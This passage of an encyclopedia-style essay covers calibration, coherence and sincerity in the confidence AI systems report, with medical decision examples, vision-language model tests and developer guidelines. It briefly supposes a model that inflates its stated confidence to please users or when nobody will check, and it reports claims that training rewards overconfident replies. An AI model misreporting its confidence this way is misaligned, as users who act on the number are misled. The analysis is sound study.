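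Sliwa and Horowitz reply that Ana should be 60 per cent confident in whichever conclusion the evidence really supports, which here is Anton's. This keeps the evidence relevant, but Ana cannot follow the advice because she has misjudged which conclusion the evidence supports. Schoenfield adds that their reply abandons the comparison with instruments. When a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, people should be 50 per cent confident that it is 53 degrees, and nobody would suggest being 50 per cent confident in whatever the temperature actually is.

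Schoenfield's own solution treats the rule as advice on how to reason, not as an account of what the evidence supports. On this view, Ana is sensible, from her own perspective, to lower her confidence to 60 per cent, even though her evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Schoenfield presents this as a sketch and leaves open how the two kinds of assessment fit together.

Much of the objection does not apply to a listener. A patient who gets a probability of cancer from a system usually cannot read the scan and so has no other evidence to neglect. It is reasonable for the patient to rely on the number as they would on a thermometer reading. A radiologist who adopts the number solely because of the system's record ignores what she can see in the scan. She would do better to find out how often she was right in past cases where she and the system disagreed.

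A track record is evidence of reliability only if someone checks the answers independently of the source that gave them. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who judges his past decisions correct because he is confident of them, and so credits himself with an excellent record. A user makes the same mistake by asking a language model to grade its own answers and then treating the grades as evidence of its reliability.

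### What a decision needs from the number

Many decisions depend on whether a probability is above a threshold. Suppose a biopsy does 1 unit of harm whether or not the patient has cancer, and a missed cancer does 10 units, which a biopsy would prevent. A doctor should then order a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 0.1.

This decision depends on the system's calibration. In the forecasts Nel collected, events that Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average probability of 5 per cent happened 19 per cent of the time. If a system had the same fault with skin lesions, a doctor who trusted its 5 per cent would skip the biopsy, avoiding 1 unit of harm but causing an average of 1.9. Miscalibration far from the threshold would do no harm, because a doctor given a probability of 60 per cent would order the biopsy, as they would if they knew the true frequency was 40. The system therefore needs to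 be calibrated for patients like this one and for probabilities near 10 per cent, and its average error over all medical questions is a poor guide to either.

Coherence matters when a decision combines several numbers. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and a system asked about each separately gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. One drug does 10 units of good against the first disease only, and another does 8 against either of the others.

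| How the doctor gets the probability of the second or third disease | Expected good of the first drug | Expected good of the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 0.4 and 0.3 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 |
| Subtracting 0.5 from 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |

Which drug looks better depends on which calculation the doctor does. Each of the three numbers could exactly match the outcome frequency across all the questions on which the system stated it, so a calibration test on single questions might not detect the inconsistency. A coherent system would give the same answer with either calculation, but that answer could be wrong if its probabilities were far from the frequencies.

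Calibrated, coherent probabilities for single events are not enough for some decisions. A hospital may need to know how likely a storm is to cut off both its mains supply and its backup generator. If a system gives each failure a probability of 0.1, coherence requires only that the probability of both be between 0 and 0.1. It is 0.01 if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they always happen together, for example because the same flood causes both. Good calibration on single failures doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. The hospital should ask the system directly for the probability of both failures, and check its record on joint failures if one exists.

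### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers make a category error when they evaluate a sentence such as "I'm 95% sure" by calibration alone. Calibration fits signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities. A written statement of confidence is testimony, and listeners judge witnesses partly by their reasons and by how they respond to challenges. A language model, unlike a thermometer, can give reasons. When it describes an image, its authority depends on what it could see, as a witness's does.

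The paper derives three requirements from this. A model's confidence should fall when something undermines its evidence, its confidence should be consistent with the reasons it gives, and its verbal report should fit the image. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images while the researchers added visual noise, covered part of the image, challenged the answer in text, or applied pressure without giving a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when the image was mildly degraded, even as the evidence it cited weakened.

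Thirty items and one model are enough to illustrate the failure, but not to show how common it is. The paper argues that overall calibration would reveal the overconfidence but miss the failure to respond to weakening evidence. A finer frequency test could catch much of that second failure too. If confidence stays at 95 per cent while accuracy falls from 95 to 70 per cent as the images degrade, a tester who sorts the answers by image degradation will find miscalibration on the degraded images. Similarly, a model that lowers its confidence under pressure that adds no evidence, while its answers remain as accurate as before, will be underconfident on those answers.

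A model's reasons for its stated confidence are most useful when there is no record of its accuracy on similar questions. A user who asks about an unusual photograph of a bird, for example, can still check whether the bird has the striped wing mentioned in the answer. This check has limits, because the reasons can be good even if the stated number has little to do with them.

DeVilling (2025) makes a related complaint in *The Polite Liar*, a single-author preprint without experiments. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70 per cent in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", a user who trusts the phrasing will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. DeVilling blames training on human ratings, which tends to reward fluent and confident replies, and concludes that calibration is no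 substitute for humility in what a model tells people.

This objection is sound against testing only internal probabilities, which the user never sees, but much weaker against testing the stated number. If the model had written "70 per cent", its users would have known how far to trust it. DeVilling still prefers a forecaster who says "It might rain" when unsure to one whose 60 per cent forecasts come true 60 per cent of the time, although the vaguer phrase gives a listener less to act on.

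In a preprint, DeVilling proposes dividing how confidently a model expresses a claim by how well evidence supports it. The ideal ratio is about 1, and a much higher one means the model is overreaching. DeVilling admits that nobody has a good way to measure the support and offers the ratio as a guiding idea. One suggested stand-in for support is how much an answer overlaps with text from authoritative sources, but a falsehood repeated in many reference works would then count as well supported.

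A listener can also object that a sincere report is no use if it is inaccurate. People who rely on a model that sincerely reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only half the time will make bad decisions. If its developers add a program that changes 90 to 50 before the user sees it, the new number doesn't express the model's own confidence, but it is a better guide for decisions. Sincerity is also hard to establish in models that often fail to act on the confidence they state.

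Sincerity matters to a listener indirectly, because honest reporting helps keep the relation between the stated number and the outcomes stable, and the listener depends on that relation. If a model always states 90 per cent when it is right half the time, the listener can easily correct the number by Roush's rule. Correction is much harder if the model inflates its confidence only when doing so is likely to please the user, or when nobody is likely to check, because its test record then no longer applies to the case at hand.

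### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and to be transparent about their own confidence. "Calibrated" suggests the frequency standard, while transparency concerns sincerity, meaning that a model expresses the confidence it actually has. The two conflict if, for example, a model is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. It can be transparent by stating 90 or calibrated by stating 60, but it can do both only if its underlying confidence changes.

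OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In versions from 2025, it tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and by default to use ordinary language, giving percentages only on request.

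Like a proper score, the ranking rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. The model then does best by answering confidently when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right and not answering otherwise, so it never gains by hedging. If a confident wrong answer instead scores −6, which still fits the ranking, hedging is best when the model is between 50 and 87.5 per cent likely to be right.

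This wording doesn't require a model's probabilities for related claims to be consistent. A model could follow it in each conversation and still give inconsistent probabilities to different users. Preferring ordinary language also makes either standard harder to test, since a tester must first decide what frequency "I think" should correspond to.

### The evidence behind the number

Two systems can state the same number on very different evidence. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) describes two urns of black and white balls. An observer has seen two draws from one urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the other, half of them black. A single probability that the next ball is black would be 0.5 for either urn. Yet many people would rather bet on the second urn, and Hill thinks that preference is reasonable.

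Hill proposes reporting both a probability and how well the evidence supports it. For the first urn, an expert might have little support for the exact figure of 0.5, more for a range from 0.25 to 0.75, and a great deal for a range from 0.01 to 0.99. The higher the stakes, the better supported a probability must be before someone relies on it. A person might use 0.5 for a $1 bet on the first urn but plan for the worst figure in the wider range when $10 million is at stake. The expert reports the ranges, and the decision-maker chooses how cautious to be.

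The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already writes in this style. One of its reports states with "medium confidence" that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Two experts may mean different things by "medium", so Hill suggests a common scale based on an urn of 20 red and blue balls. If someone draws 2n balls, replacing each one, and exactly n are red, then a larger n gives better evidence that the chance of red is at least 0.4. An expert can then report that a climate judgement is as well supported as that claim about the urn would be after, say, 100 draws. The scale assumes that rational people must be more confident in claims that have objectively more evidence behind them, which Hill calls a weight-of-evidence version of the Principal Principle.

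A defender of single numbers can reply that only the probability affects the expected winnings on a single bet that a person must take or leave now. On this view, a person who prefers the second urn is valuing information they will never use. The reply is weaker when more evidence is coming. By the counting rule that Dawid discussed, drawing one more black ball raises the probability for the first urn from 0.5 to 0.6 but barely changes it for the second. A user who has their own evidence, or can wait for some, therefore needs to know how far that evidence should move the system's number.

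A label such as "medium confidence" would need testing as much as the number does. A tester could check whether the probabilities a system labels as weakly supported change more with new evidence than those it labels as strongly supported. A plain description of the evidence may be more useful than a label. If a system states 70 per cent and adds that its information ends in June, a user asking about August can tell that the question belongs to the class in which only 40 per cent of the answers were right.
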